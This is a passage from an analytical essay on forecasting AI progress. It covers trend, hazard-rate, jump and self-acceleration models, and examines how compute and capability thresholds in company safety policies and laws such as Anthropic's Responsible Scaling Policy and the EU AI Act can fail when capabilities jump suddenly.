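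Costa also compared two versions of METR's time horizon tests, using seven models that METR had measured on both. One doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Changing to the new version would by itself shorten a forecast doubling time of 5.5 months to about 4.6 months, with a range of 4.0 to 5.4 months given the uncertainty in Costa's estimate.

This probably affected a forecast by Kokotajlo and colleagues. In April 2026, they moved their dates earlier, switched to the new version and cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Their reasons were the new version's faster trend, results from new models and further analysis of the data. The new version may well be more accurate, but a revision due to a better measure isn't evidence that AI has sped up.

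Nearly three-quarters of the quantitative results in Costa's audit came from METR's time horizon tests, so a fault in those tests could mislead many forecasters at once. Running more models on both the old and new versions of the tests would help to separate a change in AI from a change in measurement. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference in slope between two versions would require testing roughly 23 to 31 models on both.

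## Forecasting methods that allow for breakthroughs

Many of the failed forecasts gave a single best guess with no estimate of its likely error. Several methods instead give a range of dates with a probability for each, so the forecast includes the chance of an early breakthrough. The simplest method assumes only that future errors will resemble past ones. The most complex methods model how AI speeds up its own development, which requires many more assumptions.

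### A trend with a measured error

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated progress as a random walk with drift. If *y* is the logarithm of a technology's unit cost, then

*y*(next year) = *y*(this year) + μ + random shock

where μ is the average yearly change and the shocks follow a bell curve with standard deviation *K*. The shocks are permanent. If the cost falls unusually far in one year, the next year starts from that lower cost.

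The forecaster measures the average change over the last *m* years and extends it τ years ahead. In units of the estimated *K*², the mean squared error is

(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which more past data cannot remove. The τ²/*m* comes from misjudging the trend, and the factor in front accounts for the uncertainty in estimating *K* from only a few years of data. With five years of data, the typical error is about 1.5*K* one year ahead, 4.5*K* five years ahead and 7.7*K* ten years ahead. With sixteen years of data, the five-year error falls to about 2.8*K*.

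Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, including transistors and Japanese beer. They made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, up to 20 years ahead, each using only the five most recent yearly changes. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond could match the observed errors by assuming that 63% of each shock carries over into the following year, so that a fast year tends to precede another fast one. They found little evidence of heavy tails. For solar panels, whose price had been falling by about 10% a year, the method gave a 5% chance that the 2030 price would be no lower than the 2013 price.

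Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. The size of the shocks, *K*, was roughly three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. If AI behaved the same way, a two-year forecast based on five years of data would typically be off by about 1.8 years of progress, even without carry-over.

The method allows only for surprises like those in the historical data. Some of the 53 technologies did have trend breaks, and the measured errors include their effect. But the data are unit costs, which usually change more smoothly than the best performance, and Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement. A forecaster who had applied the method to chemical explosives in 1938 would have found a small *K* and given nuclear weapons practically no chance.

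### How long people have been trying

Some forecasters ignore the trend and estimate a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. It estimates how likely AGI would seem to someone who knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that nobody had built AGI yet.

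It starts from a rule devised by the mathematician Laplace. If something has failed *n* times and never succeeded, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). Counting each year from 1956 to 2020 as a failed attempt gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the following year and about 20% for the sixteen years to 2036. But the rule also gives a 50% chance of success in the very first year, which is far too high for AGI. Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose a different first-year chance, *p*. In the simplest version, the chance after *n* failures is

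1 / (*n* + 1/*p*)

Laplace's rule is the case where *p* is 1/2. Davidson compared AGI with other ambitious technologies that a serious field was trying to build, and with inventions that transformed work, and arrived at a *p* between 1/1000 and 1/100. If *p* is 1/300, the chance of AGI is 1 in 364 for the next year and about 4% by 2036.

An attempt can be a calendar year, or it can be a fixed percentage increase in the total amount of research or in the computing power behind the largest systems. Research and computing power both grow quickly, so using them puts more attempts in the coming years and raises the central estimate from 4% to 8% for research and 15% for computing power. Davidson's overall estimate, a weighted average of several versions, was 8% by 2036, and plausible choices gave anything from 1% to 18%.

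Most of that range comes from *p*, which is largely a matter of judgement. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Epoch AI's visual guide to the method, objects that there was no clear first attempt and that its chance of success therefore has no sensible value. Davidson answers that the attempts needn't be real events, because the formula is only a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort AGI might require.

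A more practical weakness is that the method uses only whether AGI has been achieved, not how close it is. Six more years without AGI would lower the estimated yearly chance from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370, even if models had improved enormously in the meantime. Davidson meant the result as a starting point for forecasters to adjust when they have other evidence.

Mathematical conjectures provide some data on how long hard problems stay open. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, reports on a list that AI Impacts took from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. The share still unsolved decays exponentially with a half-life of 117 years, which means that an open conjecture has a constant chance of about 0.6% a year of being solved. On that curve, a conjecture open for two centuries is as likely to be solved next year as one posed yesterday, whereas under Davidson's formula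 the chance falls with every failure.

The list covers only conjectures that people remember. Bergal points out either that these may be unusually hard or that conjectures may be more likely to be remembered if somebody solved them. The rate also reflects past effort and tools. At 0.6% a year, ten open conjectures would together produce about one solution every 17 years, yet AI models settled several famous problems within months in autumn 2026. A hazard rate per calendar year is a poor guide when the effort made each year changes that much, which is a good reason to count attempts by computing power, as one of Davidson's versions does.

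### A steady trend plus random jumps

A forecaster can also keep the trend and add jumps that arrive at random. This is the simplest way to relax the assumption that AI research is just hill-climbing, which *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists as a common mistake.

Suppose a capability threshold is 30 points away on an index that rises by 15 points a year on average. That is close to the recent pace of the ECI, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. A straight line reaches the threshold in two years. Now suppose that only 10 of the 15 points are steady progress, and that the rest comes from 10-point jumps, which arrive independently and once every two years on average. The expected number of jumps in *t* years is *t*/2, and the chance of exactly *k* jumps is

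e^(−*t*/2) × (*t*/2)^*k* / *k*!

After one year, steady progress has covered 10 points, and the other 20 require at least two jumps. The chance of no jump in a year is 60.7% and the chance of exactly one is 30.3%, so the chance of two or more is 9%.

After two years, steady progress has covered 20 points, so a single jump is enough. The chance of no jump in two years is e^(−1), or 37%, so the chance of crossing the threshold by then is 63%.

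Steady progress alone reaches the threshold after three years. The model takes that long only if there has been no jump, which has a probability of e^(−1.5), or 22%. In the remaining 15% of cases, the first jump comes between the second and third year and immediately takes the model across the threshold.

The median is still two years, exactly as on the straight line. A policy-maker who saw only the median wouldn't learn that there is a 9% chance of crossing within one year. That chance also depends on the size of the jumps and whether they come together, even if average progress stays at 15 points a year:

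| Source of the other 5 points a year | Within nine months | Within one year | Within two years | Takes the full three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 10-point jump every two years | 0.7% | 9% | 63% | 22% |
| Two 10-point jumps together every four years | 1.6% | 22% | 39% | 47% |
| One 30-point jump every six years | 12% | 15% | 28% | 61% |

Rare, large jumps make both early and late dates more likely. In the last row, the median crossing time is three years, a year later than on the straight line, but the chance of crossing within nine months is about 17 times as high as in the first row. The nine-month column matters most for safeguards because nine months is the lead time in the earlier example.

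A forecaster can rarely tell from a short record which row applies. If jumps arrive once every two years on average, a four-year record has a 14% chance of containing none and a 14% chance of containing four or more. Even if the record contains two, the expected number, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one jump every 16 years to almost two a year. Across that range, with the steady progress and the size of the jumps unchanged, the chance of crossing the threshold within one year ranges from 0.2% to 54%.

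The size of a jump is even harder to estimate. Two examples give almost no information about how large the largest jumps can be, which matters most if the distribution is heavy-tailed. Forecasters may not even be able to tell whether a jump has happened, because a few months of fast progress between two test dates would look the same. Longer records from other technologies would help, but forecasters would then have to decide which technologies resemble AI.

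Treating jumps as independent also leaves out clustering. Yin and Wang found that records in research tend to come in bursts, and the middle row of the table shows a simple case in which jumps always come in pairs. If bursts are real, a forecaster should raise the chance of another jump soon after the first. The model here incautiously treats each jump as finished and returns to 10 points a year. It therefore also misses trend breaks, even though most of the sharp changes in rate that AI Impacts found coincided with a jump.

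### Several curves weighted by past success

When several curves fit the data, a forecaster can keep them all and give more weight to those that have predicted well. The forecaster first tests each curve's predictions on past data, as Epoch AI did with its eight curves. Each curve is then commonly weighted by one over its mean squared error.

Suppose three curves had typical errors of 2, 3 and 6 points. Their weights are in the ratio 9 to 4 to 1, or 64%, 29% and 7%. If the first curve reaches the threshold in 24 months, the second reaches it in 15 months and the third levels off below it, the combined forecast gives a 29% chance of crossing by month 15, a 93% chance by month 24 and a 7% chance of never crossing. The forecaster should report these three cases separately, since an average date would not show the possible crossing at month 15.

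Small differences in past error may be due to luck. Epoch AI checked this by leaving out a few data points at a time, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Several curves often passed, so using only the winner would have overstated the certainty of the forecast. One alternative is to weight all the curves equally. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), a study of forecasts of Singapore's economic growth, finds equal weights particularly useful when the candidates perform about equally well, but notes that they can't favour a candidate that is consistently better.

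Combining forecasts from different curves helps less if they tend to have similar errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law and found that in the vast majority of cases their errors had the same sign and a similar size. Averaging two such forecasts hardly reduces the error, and their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

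Breakthroughs pose a deeper problem, because the weights favor curves that predicted the past. Before September 2024, a curve with a jump for reasoning models would have received no weight. Its weight would have risen quickly afterwards, but by then a safeguard with a long lead time could already have been late. Past errors also can't settle a disagreement about future inventions. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to much the same data as METR's exponential, and which curve would predict better from mid-2026 depended on whether another breakthrough arrived.

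### Models in which AI speeds up research

The AI Futures Model is meant to describe what causes progress, and it has three stages. In the first, the AI Futures Project extends METR's trend in time horizons to the task length at which it guesses AI could do all of a company's coding. The projected trend flattens if spending, chips or staff grow more slowly, and steepens if AI speeds up research or if longer horizons become easier to reach.

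The second stage covers research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. It ends when AI matches the best human researcher. In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. The model estimates how long this process takes to produce superintelligence, or whether it stalls until more computing power is available.

The stages share the same feedback loop. Research effort is research taste multiplied by the rate at which a company can run useful experiments, which depends on both coding and computing power. If *S* is the efficiency of AI software, it grows as

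d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 − β) × research effort

where β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose computing power is fixed and better software raises research effort in proportion to *S*^*m*. The percentage growth rate of *S* is then proportional to *S*^(*m* − β). If *m* is larger than β by 0.39, each doubling of efficiency takes 24% less time than the last. If it is smaller by 0.39, each takes 31% longer. A modest change in one uncertain number can therefore turn an accelerating forecast into a slowing one.

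The AI Futures Project handles this uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation, running its model many times with different input values. The forecast probability of reaching a milestone by a given date is the share of runs that do so. The project says that only some of the inputs are supported by data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Its forecasters then adjust the results. Lifland moved the model's median for full coding automation from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. The adjusted forecast had a 10% chance that full coding automation would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085.

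Even so, the acceleration that METR reported in November was far outside the range Lifland and colleagues expected from their model. They then kept only the simulated runs that matched METR's figures. In these runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May, because growth between the two dates was slower than in most of the runs. Such filtering is a quick way to learn from a surprise, but it makes the forecast depend on the few runs that were least likely under the model, where its equations are least tested.

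Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* presents a rival model with equally wide ranges. It estimates that AI able to automate software research would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024. Progress would then accelerate only if a certain ratio exceeds 1. The paper estimates that ratio at 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and the chance of acceleration at about 60%.

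A causal model has separate parts, so forecasters can use new evidence to update each one. After METR's report on Anthropic, Davidson did this for the loop in which better models speed up the research that improves them, dividing it into three links. The link from better models to more research labour looked much stronger than expected. The link from more research labour to more total research effort looked only slightly stronger. The evidence rules out the view that labour barely helps unless computing power grows faster too, but a shortage of computing power could still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. The third link, from research effort to better models, looked a bit stronger. Davidson concluded that a self-sustaining acceleration had become more likely but was far from inevitable.

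Each run of the AI Futures Model follows smooth equations, so the model's spread of dates comes from uncertainty about the inputs. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead models improvements that arrive at random. Each improvement multiplies the quality of AI software, and better software makes the next improvement arrive sooner. If this feedback is strong enough, progress becomes infinite on a finite date. The infinite result is a sign that the model has broken down, not a prediction, but the date is still a useful marker for very fast progress.

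If the inputs are known exactly, the uncertainty about the time remaining stays proportional to the expected time remaining, whether that is two years or two weeks. With Li and colleagues' illustrative inputs, the standard deviation is about 37% of the expected time remaining if each improvement doubles the quality of the software, and about 14% if each improvement adds 10%.

They also calculated how many improvements an observer would need to see to distinguish acceleration from a constant rate of discovery. For small improvements, the number is approximately

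(12*z*²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

where ℓ is the rise in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each improvement and *z* is 1.645 for a 5% chance of error. If each improvement adds 10% to software quality, the same inputs make ℓ about 0.037, and the observer needs about 29 improvements. Starting from a doubling time of four and a half months, these would take about 11 months to arrive, out of an expected 17 before the breakdown. Real observers would probably need longer, because the calculation assumes that they see every improvement as it happens and know the original rate.

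Li and colleagues found that if the model includes a fixed delay before each improvement can help with research, there is no date when progress becomes infinite, however short the delay, though progress can still become extremely fast. A structural choice like this can change the forecast more than a better estimate of any input.

### The early tail

Policy-makers should ask for the whole distribution of forecast dates instead of planning around the median. They especially need to know the probability that models will reach the dangerous level before the safeguards are ready.

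In the first row of the jump table, the median time until models cross the threshold is 24 months. If safeguards take nine months to prepare, someone who trusted that date would begin work in month 15, and there would be a 26% chance that models crossed the threshold before the safeguards were ready. Beginning in month 6 would reduce that chance to 13%, and beginning immediately would reduce it to 0.7%. The median is the same under all three plans, so nobody could use it to choose between them.

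In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord shows that a single date can leave out much of a forecaster's uncertainty. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, about four years away. But Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would arrive within one year and another 10% that it would take more than 25. Ord thinks almost everyone would take "4 years" to mean between three and five. A forecast's range should also account for disagreement between forecasters, since each one's distribution leaves out the chance that someone else has a better model.

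A wide range of forecast dates doesn't justify planning around the most convenient one. Ord compares this to a mayor carrying on as if the local volcano won't erupt next year after learning that there's a 20% chance it will. Summarising an August 2026 interview with Ord, Wiblin reports a median of 2038 for AI that could transform the world, but also that Ord couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. Ord wants governments to hedge against early arrival and to build institutions that will take years to produce benefits.

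The early tail is also the part of the distribution that the data support least, as the range from 0.2% to 54% showed. A policy-maker should therefore ask for estimates of it under several assumptions about the size and frequency of jumps, and ask which observation would change those estimates most. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose scenarios to prepare for, as defence planners prepare for attacks they consider unlikely. They also want forecasts that are conditional on decisions, because a government that knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would make it 10%.

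## Thresholds in company policies and laws, and how a jump defeats them

Few of the rules now in force require a full distribution of dates, but most still imply a forecast by setting an interval between tests, a margin below the dangerous level, or an amount of computing power. A jump can make that forecast wrong even if everyone follows the rule.

### Compute, capability and risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sorts thresholds by what they measure. A compute threshold is based on the amount of compute used in training. Developers know this amount early, often before training starts, but it is a very imperfect guide to danger. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do, which is a better guide but requires testing. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a regulator might rule that no model may raise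 the chance of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a few percentage points.

Some older industries use risk thresholds. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet estimate the risks of AI reliably enough to use such limits directly. A strict limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. The researchers recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, basing decisions mainly on those, and using compute only as a first filter for models that need a closer look.

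Lawmakers have mostly used compute as that kind of filter. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. California's total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and therefore the extra training that produces a reasoning model, but not the compute that a finished model uses to answer.

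A fixed compute threshold becomes less protective as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and training becomes three times as efficient every year. After a little over two years, a developer could build an equally able model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below even the European threshold. A single tenfold gain in efficiency would have the same effect immediately. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on other criteria, such as benchmark results or number of users, but officials would first have to notice the model.

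The American laws also depend on the companies' own capability thresholds. A large developer in California must publish a framework that explains how it defines and assesses dangerous levels of capability, but the law doesn't set those levels. Any weakness in a company's thresholds therefore weakens its legal duty too.

### When companies test again

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026.

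Anthropic originally planned to test its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after pretraining. It wanted the tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold rise in effective compute away from the dangerous level. A model that only just passed one test could have four times as much effective compute by the next, leaving only a 1.5-fold buffer.

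OpenAI and Google DeepMind also tied their early tests to effective compute. The calendar times below are based on an assumed fifteenfold annual growth in effective compute, the product of the fivefold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency used earlier.

| Early policy | Rise in effective compute before a new test | Time at fifteenfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 times | 3.1 months |
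| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | 6.1 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | 7.9 months |

On the same assumption, the last factor of 1.5 in Anthropic's buffer lasts less than two months.

Tying tests to effective compute has an advantage over tying them to the calendar, because the tests come sooner if research speeds up. But the safeguards still take as long to build. A company also has to know its effective compute, and efficiency gains are usually estimated from pretraining loss, which largely misses improvements from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's 2023 framework partly allowed for this by also requiring a test after any major algorithmic breakthrough.

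Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024. In its log of policy changes, it admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, because it had no way to predict confidently how much ability further scaling would add. It considered the risk minimal at the time because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

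Anthropic replaced the buffer with a requirement that its staff argue that a model was still far enough from a threshold, using informal estimates of the effects of more scaling and research. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time, the company could release a model with ordinary safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. This standard relies on an unquantified forecast of how far models will advance before the next test.

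The same revision lengthened the interval for improvements after pretraining from three months to six, because the shorter cycle had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. OpenAI had released o1-preview a month earlier, and most of that model's gain came from training after pretraining. Anthropic had a good reason for the change, but made it just before this kind of progress sped up.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contains a more explicit forecast. The company defines critical capability levels and runs early-warning evaluations. In the February 2025 version, these evaluations have an alert threshold, a score meant to show that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. To set that score, the company has to predict how much models will improve between rounds.

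The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous capability. A "high" capability requires safeguards before release, and a "critical" one requires them during development too. A model can count as critical by helping OpenAI produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. After four months at five times the 2024 pace, the company would have made 20 months of progress at the old rate before it could be sure that the model had reached the critical level.

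Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories define tiers of risk and must explicitly forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Such a forecast is close to what a planner needs, but a company could also comply with a range that leaves out the chance of a very early date.

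### One buffer in numbers

Suppose ability rises by 15 points a year on some index, a company tests its models every three months, and its safeguards take six months to build. In the worst case, the safeguards are ready nine months after ability crosses the trigger, so by the earlier formula the company needs a buffer of 11.25 points.

The table shows what happens to this buffer if progress differs from the forecast.

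| Progress after the trigger | Time until the dangerous level | Delay before safeguards are ready |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year, as forecast | 9 months | none |
| 30 points a year | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| One jump of 6 points, then 15 a year | 4.2 months | 4.8 months |
| One jump of 6 points, then 30 a year | 2.1 months | 6.9 months |

A jump of 6 points is only about five months of progress at the old rate, far too small for a historian to record as a discontinuity. Yet it makes the safeguards slightly later here than a permanent doubling of the rate would. If the company's safeguards took two years instead of six months, the doubling would cause the longer delay. The buffer would be 33.75 points, and the safeguards would be 13.5 months late after a doubling but still only 4.8 months late after the jump. The longer a company needs to respond, the more a trend break matters relative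 to a small jump.

The delay also depends on when the 6-point jump comes. It is only 1.8 months if the jump comes the day before a test, because the company discovers it at once, and one month if the jump comes eight months after a model passed the trigger, when the safeguards are nearly finished.

These numbers are invented, but METR's estimates imply a similar doubling for Anthropic. The industry's ECI stayed on trend, so a regulator who based such a buffer on the industry's best score would have been roughly right about the rate, but Anthropic would have been wrong about its own rate by a factor of two.

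### How thresholds fail

In the example, the company at least finds out before models reach the dangerous level. But a jump of more than 11.25 points between two tests would take a model from below the trigger to beyond the dangerous level, and the company would first see this at the next test. The same can happen without a jump if the tests understate ability. In 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason in writing or taking the best of several answers. Much of Minerva's gain on MATH came from a technique of this kind. Anthropic also admitted that one set of tests was three days late, but this hardly matters, because at 15 points a year models improve by only about an eighth of a point in three days.

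Tests can also stop giving a clear answer near the threshold, where a company needs them most. In the announcement of its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) described preset capability levels as "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

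Even if a company detects a danger in time, it may not have safeguards ready. Anthropic turned on its stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025, about twenty months after it first published the policy that called for them. It did so as a precaution, before it was certain that its models had reached the threshold. This was a success for the policy, which Anthropic credits with pushing it to develop better filters for dangerous content.

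Later safeguards may be much harder. Anthropic quotes a report from the research organisation RAND that describes RAND's highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". If nobody knows how long a safeguard will take, nobody can calculate the buffer, and the threshold would fail even if progress were perfectly regular.

A proxy can also stop tracking ability, as happened most clearly when reasoning models arrived. Under a threshold set on pretraining loss, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 would have looked almost the same, although the gap between them on the ECI equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. Under a threshold set on training compute, they would have differed somewhat, but by much less than the usual relation between compute and ability would imply for a gain that large. The opposite error is also possible. In 2026,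 OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but the indices didn't, so a rule based on loss might have raised an alarm when a rule based on the ECI would not have.

Finally, a company can rewrite a rule once its models come close to the threshold. Anthropic has repeatedly changed its threshold for AI that automates AI research. ETO AGORA, a collection of AI governance documents, has a copy of the *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* with an early wording of the threshold, and Anthropic's own logs record the later changes.

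| Date | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or can dramatically speed up effective scaling |
| March 2025 | Two separate thresholds, one for each of these abilities |
| February 2026 | One threshold: AI can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | The doubling refers to progress in overall AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity |
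| July 2026 | The threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, however much AI contributes |

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the lower threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that such judgements were becoming harder and more subjective than it liked. Two weeks later it removed the threshold. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from models with goals of their own and explaining how the company had reduced those risks. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer commits to producing one, though its new risk reports may contain some of the same analysis.

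The February rewrite also dropped a pledge to pause. Semafor's report on the change, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others went on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

Williams and Freund see a case for the rewrite. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a high threshold could have forced very costly measures or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. They think it is better to be honest about what the company would do than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't keep. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and that the old pledge had an escape clause if competitors pressed ahead. They still worry that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely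 to release a model with unacceptable risks.

Other rules also leave room for changes. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In California, a large developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies may rewrite their rules even without a jump. A slow approach to a threshold gives a company more time to learn how burdensome the rule will be, so smooth progress may even make a rewrite more likely.

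### Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold

The policy in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at double the normal rate. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
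- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that continuing the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year.

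The July clarification excludes some large effects of AI. Suppose compute stops growing and AI raises the yearly gain from algorithms from threefold to ninefold. Effective compute still grows ninefold a year, so the threshold isn't met, although AI has doubled the pace of algorithmic progress. Anthropic reasoned that such a steady trend might continue, while the threshold is meant to detect the start of rapid self-improvement.

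Judging whether the threshold has been met has proved difficult. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it didn't adequately support its findings on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, and METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

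Anthropic's next risk report, in August, covered its models as of 15 July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two and was fairly confident that AI hadn't caused the speed-up in 2025, though it thought AI was now a key reason the faster pace had continued. METR calculated that figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, so the July data couldn't show whether the models had crossed the threshold.

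Anthropic's language then changed quickly in documents for its planned public share sale. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. In an amended filing on 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and also stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Four days later, Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra compared the policy with METR's newly published assessment and thought both conditions appeared to be met.

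This is a reasonable reading of the text. The second condition requires only that automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, and METR's judgement that AI probably caused most of the acceleration is enough to meet it. Whether the first condition is met is less certain, because METR's range for the acceleration runs from 1.3 to 3.

The policy measures a doubling by a year's total progress, so one large jump followed by a modestly faster trend could meet the first condition. Something like that may have happened, on dprkay's account of Anthropic's scores. The second condition would exclude a jump that won't be repeated, since it gives no reason to expect even greater acceleration. But it takes many months of further scores to distinguish a level jump from a trend break, and a company that waited for them would lose the time that the threshold was supposed to provide.

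On 9 November, Anthropic said in its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors it had determined that the company did meet the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress rather than on its current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

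The words "or expect" in the policy made this possible. Benchmark scores reflect research that a company has already finished, so a rule based only on observed progress will trigger late. METR dates the faster trend at Anthropic from October 2025, about thirteen months before the determination. At double speed, that is 26 months of progress at the old rate. The determination may have been less than thirteen months late, because AI may not have been the main cause of the faster trend at first. A rule that required an observed doubling would have triggered even later.

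The drawback of using a forecast is that outsiders can't check it. Anthropic didn't say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR says Anthropic kept it from publishing some evidence, including forecasts for future models. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November. Anthropic has said it is still assessing the data and what meeting the threshold implies, and will publish more.

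Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop training. It plans to pursue ambitious security research and test its models' behaviour systematically. It also plans to record all critical AI development, use AI to search the records for threats, and become better than the outsiders it pays at finding ways around its safeguards. For the industry, it recommends that developers make a strong case that even state-backed attackers and the developers' own staff couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't commit to meeting that standard alone.

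Some stronger duties depend on whether a particular model is "highly capable", which the policy defines as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. If a risk report covers such a model and leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must see the full version. If Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If Anthropic makes a determination about its overall pace while judging that its newest released model is not highly capable, it is unclear when the duty of outside review begins.

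The timing mattered less for work that Anthropic began without waiting for the threshold. It had launched its ambitious security projects by April, seven months before the November determination, so a late determination couldn't delay their start.

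## Threshold designs that depend less on forecasts

Starting work early is only one way to make a threshold less vulnerable to jumps. For each design, it helps to ask which prediction it still needs and what happens if that prediction is wrong.

### Safeguards before training starts

The most direct rule is that a developer may not start training a model until safeguards are in place for whatever the model might be able to do. Even if a forecast is wrong about when a capability will arrive, the safeguards won't be late, because training can't start without them. According to TIME's *Dario Amodei*, a profile of Anthropic's chief executive, Anthropic was the first AI company to commit to building safety measures proportionate to a new model's risks before training it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar policies.

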